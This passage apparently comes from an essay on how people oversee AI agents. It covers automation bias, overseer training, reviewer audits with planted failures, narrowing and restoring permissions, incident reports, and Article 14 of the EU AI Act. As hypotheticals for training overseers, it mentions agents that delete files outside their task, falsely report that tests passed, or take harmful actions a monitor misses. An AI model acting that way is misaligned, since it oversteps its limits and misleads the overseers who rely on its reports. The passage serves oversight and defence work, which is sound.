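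The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault before it became extremely serious, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned apparently learned more from the first miss than from the warning.

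Training with one kind of failure did not prepare people for another. On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it. Training with missed alarms made no difference. About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it, so more checking would not have been enough for them. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

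Each group had only about ten people. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The result is compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the trained group missed some faults and most of its members accepted the wrong diagnosis. The result suggests that staff who oversee AI agents should practise on each important kind of failure, such as a deletion outside the task, a false report that tests have passed, and a harmful action that the monitor doesn't flag. This practice takes time, and the exercises become outdated as agents change.

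Telling staff an agent's precise error rate might work better than a general warning, but there is little evidence for this. Participants in several of the studies of government algorithms knew that 35–40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate, but still generalised more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. A single rate also hides differences between tasks. An agent that fails 0.6% of the time overall might fail 0.1% of the time when it edits files and 10% of the time when it deletes them.

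Explaining how the system works may help more. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, instructions about simple features of an algorithm substantially improved the joint performance of people and automation, but an accurate confidence figure for each case did not. Slides published by the US National Academies summarise 15 studies of transparent automation. Transparency reduced the harm from automation failures in 12 of them and increased it in none. Someone has to keep these explanations up to date, because an explanation of an earlier version could mislead staff about the current agent.

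### Feedback on approvals and refusals

People who argued with a chatbot learned to resist a bad adviser only when they found out the right answers. Overseers need to learn how their decisions turned out too, but their work gives them lopsided feedback:

| Decision | If the action was bad | If the action was fine |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Damage may reveal the mistake | Usually nothing happens |
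| Block | The reviewer may never know for certain | Nobody learns that the agent was right |

If a company judges reviewers only by incidents, their safest course is to block anything doubtful, because a wrong approval can cause an incident that everybody hears about, while a wrong refusal mostly causes a delay that nobody traces to the reviewer. The company could correct this by running a sample of blocked actions on a copy of the system, or by asking a second reviewer to judge the sample without knowing the first decision. Both cost money, and a copy can't reproduce everything, such as how a customer would have answered an email.

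People's trust in an agent may not follow its performance even when they get feedback. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback on how well they did with automation whose reliability changed during the experiment. Trust fell in both groups and did not follow the automation's reliability, possibly because feedback on a joint result doesn't show whether the person or the machine caused an error. Overseers probably learn more from a message that a specific action by the agent, such as a deletion, was correct than from a monthly accuracy score for the whole team.

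Companies also need to know whether their reviewers are checking the agents' work carefully. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of approvals and refusals doesn't show whether an approval was careful or automatic. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known bad outputs into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. This tests the actual reviewers on the work they normally do, but a precise estimate requires many cases. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

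Such tests can also distort trust in the agent. If a manager adds four planted failures to a queue of ten flagged cases, six of which are real failures, the apparent failure rate rises from 60% to 71%. Reviewers should find out afterwards which cases were planted, so that they don't count them against the agent. The software must also prevent a planted action from taking effect if someone approves it.

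A better display does not replace these tests. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that only asked its reviewers whether the display had helped would have considered it a success.

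### Taking back one permission

After an agent deletes the wrong files, a manager could switch it off, make someone approve everything it does, or require approval only for deletions. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, 2026) offers some evidence that people find the last approach natural. Twenty university students used an AI agent for five everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom when it offered advice or little was at stake, but wanted to confirm irreversible actions that other people would see.

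The students' trust dropped most sharply, and their demand for approval was strongest, after an email task with only moderate stakes. A higher-stakes task had less effect if they could check the result. They also regretted handing over a task when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result as successful. The sample was small. The students were also supervising their own errands, so they may have been more attentive than someone who approves a stranger's work all day.

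Requiring approval for only certain kinds of action saves staff a lot of time. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, including 50 deletions, and each approval takes a minute. Approving only the deletions takes 50 minutes a day. Approving everything takes almost 17 hours, and staff would probably start rubber-stamping long before they finished. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a similar division, with automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for novel, irreversible or high-impact ones.

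The restriction may be too narrow. If the agent deleted the files because it misunderstood which project it was working on, it could also email the wrong customer, and a ban on deletions would not prevent that. The restriction should therefore cover every action that the suspected cause could affect, and managers should narrow it only as they learn more.

Restrictions also reduce how much work gets done. Less automation makes failures less damaging but reduces the benefits too, a tradeoff that the slides from the National Academies sum up as "no Free Lunch". One small compensation is that staff who make some of the decisions themselves keep the skills they need to judge the agent's. For that reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a share of decisions for people even when nothing has gone wrong.

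### Incident reports that help staff decide

Verbal trust repair can raise trust without improving the machine. An incident report can do more if it tells overseers what to do differently. It should explain what failed, which other agents share the cause, what the company has changed, how it tested the change and what could still go wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) predicts that incident reports and post-mortems will be crucial for AI agents, as they are in safety-critical industries, but this is a recommendation, not an experimental result.

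In one experiment, students searching for a camouflaged soldier relied more on an automated aid once they knew why it might err, even when the aid didn't warrant it. A report that explains a failure well but gives no evidence of a fix might have the same effect on overseers. It would be better to state plainly in the report that the fault remains, even though this leaves trust low.

Incident reports further skew the sample of an agent's work that staff see, because nobody writes one when an action goes well. Every report should therefore include the number of similar actions the agent had completed. Writing a good report takes skilled people away from other work, and staff who expect blame may leave out the most important part. Staff who rush a report may also name the wrong cause, and everyone will then watch for the wrong thing.

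### Giving autonomy back

A restriction that nobody reviews can become permanent by accident, as the temporary suppression of altitude warnings at Guam nearly did. It is better to decide in advance what the agent must do to regain its authority and by what date someone will review the evidence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's authority as reversible and justified only while current evidence supports it. On this view, an agent can lose a permission despite a long record and can regain one after a failure.

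*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes the usual steps for giving an agent more autonomy. The agent first works in "shadow mode", where it proposes actions and a person decides. Then it acts alone except at checkpoints for important actions, and finally it works freely within limited permissions. An agent that has failed could go back a step and then move up again. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, adds that each step up should bring stronger checks and clear triggers for undoing a change. It describes this rule as qualitative and not based on measurements.

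To be 95% sure that an agent's failure rate is below 0.6%, a company needs to see about 500 proposals in a row without a failure. The next table shows how often agents of different quality would pass that test if their failures are independent.

| True failure rate | Chance of 500 good proposals in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 61% |
| 0.6% | 5% |
| 2% | Less than 0.01% |

The 500-deletion test keeps out bad agents, but an agent with one-sixth of the failure rate the company allows would fail it 39% of the time. A longer test that tolerates a few failures would reject fewer good agents, but it would delay every agent. If the agent proposes 50 deletions a day, the current test already takes ten working days, and someone has to judge every deletion.

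A company can learn faster whether a fix works by recreating the conditions of the original failure and trying to make it happen again, much as OpenAI planned to attack its repaired restrictions before it restarted training. This test won't reveal other faults, so it should supplement the ordinary trial.

The standard should also be higher for longer tasks. *From Determinism to Delegation* notes that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 dependent steps only about 36% of the time, if errors are independent. To complete all 20 steps 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. An agent reliable enough to take single actions unsupervised may still need supervision on a long task.

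No published experiment has yet compared these conditions for restoring an agent's freedom on real oversight staff. Clear conditions at least make it harder for a manager under pressure to restore that freedom too early, or for an angry team to refuse it forever.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets credit. The requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 for such uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. It usually won't cover a coding agent that edits a company's files.

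Providers will have to design each high-risk system so that overseers can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and notice when something goes wrong. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the system.

A warning alone did little for the students who ran the simulated spacecraft. A company that wants its overseers to catch failures would do better to let them practise on some than to just make them aware of automation bias.

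The power to stop a system also has to work in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* distinguishes between cases where people can see a failure but get the chance to intervene too late, and cases where someone tries to stop the system and fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch errors. A stop button is of little use for an agent that can send 100 emails in a minute unless the agent also waits for approval or works slowly enough for someone to press the button in time.

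Article 14 mentions over-reliance but addresses under-reliance only indirectly, since overseers who understand a system's capacities as well as its limits should be less likely to reject it without good reason. It also lets overseers disregard a system without requiring anyone to check whether they were right to do so.

There is a good case for this imbalance, because the Act exists mainly to protect people from harm by AI systems, and an overseer who had to justify every stop might hesitate when it mattered. But disuse can harm people too. If hospital staff ignore an accurate warning system because it once failed badly, patients may suffer, even though the staff had the right under Article 14 to disregard it. Employers can address this without weakening the right to stop a system. They can let overseers stop it without asking permission, never punish a stop made in good faith, and later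 review a sample of stops to see how many were necessary.
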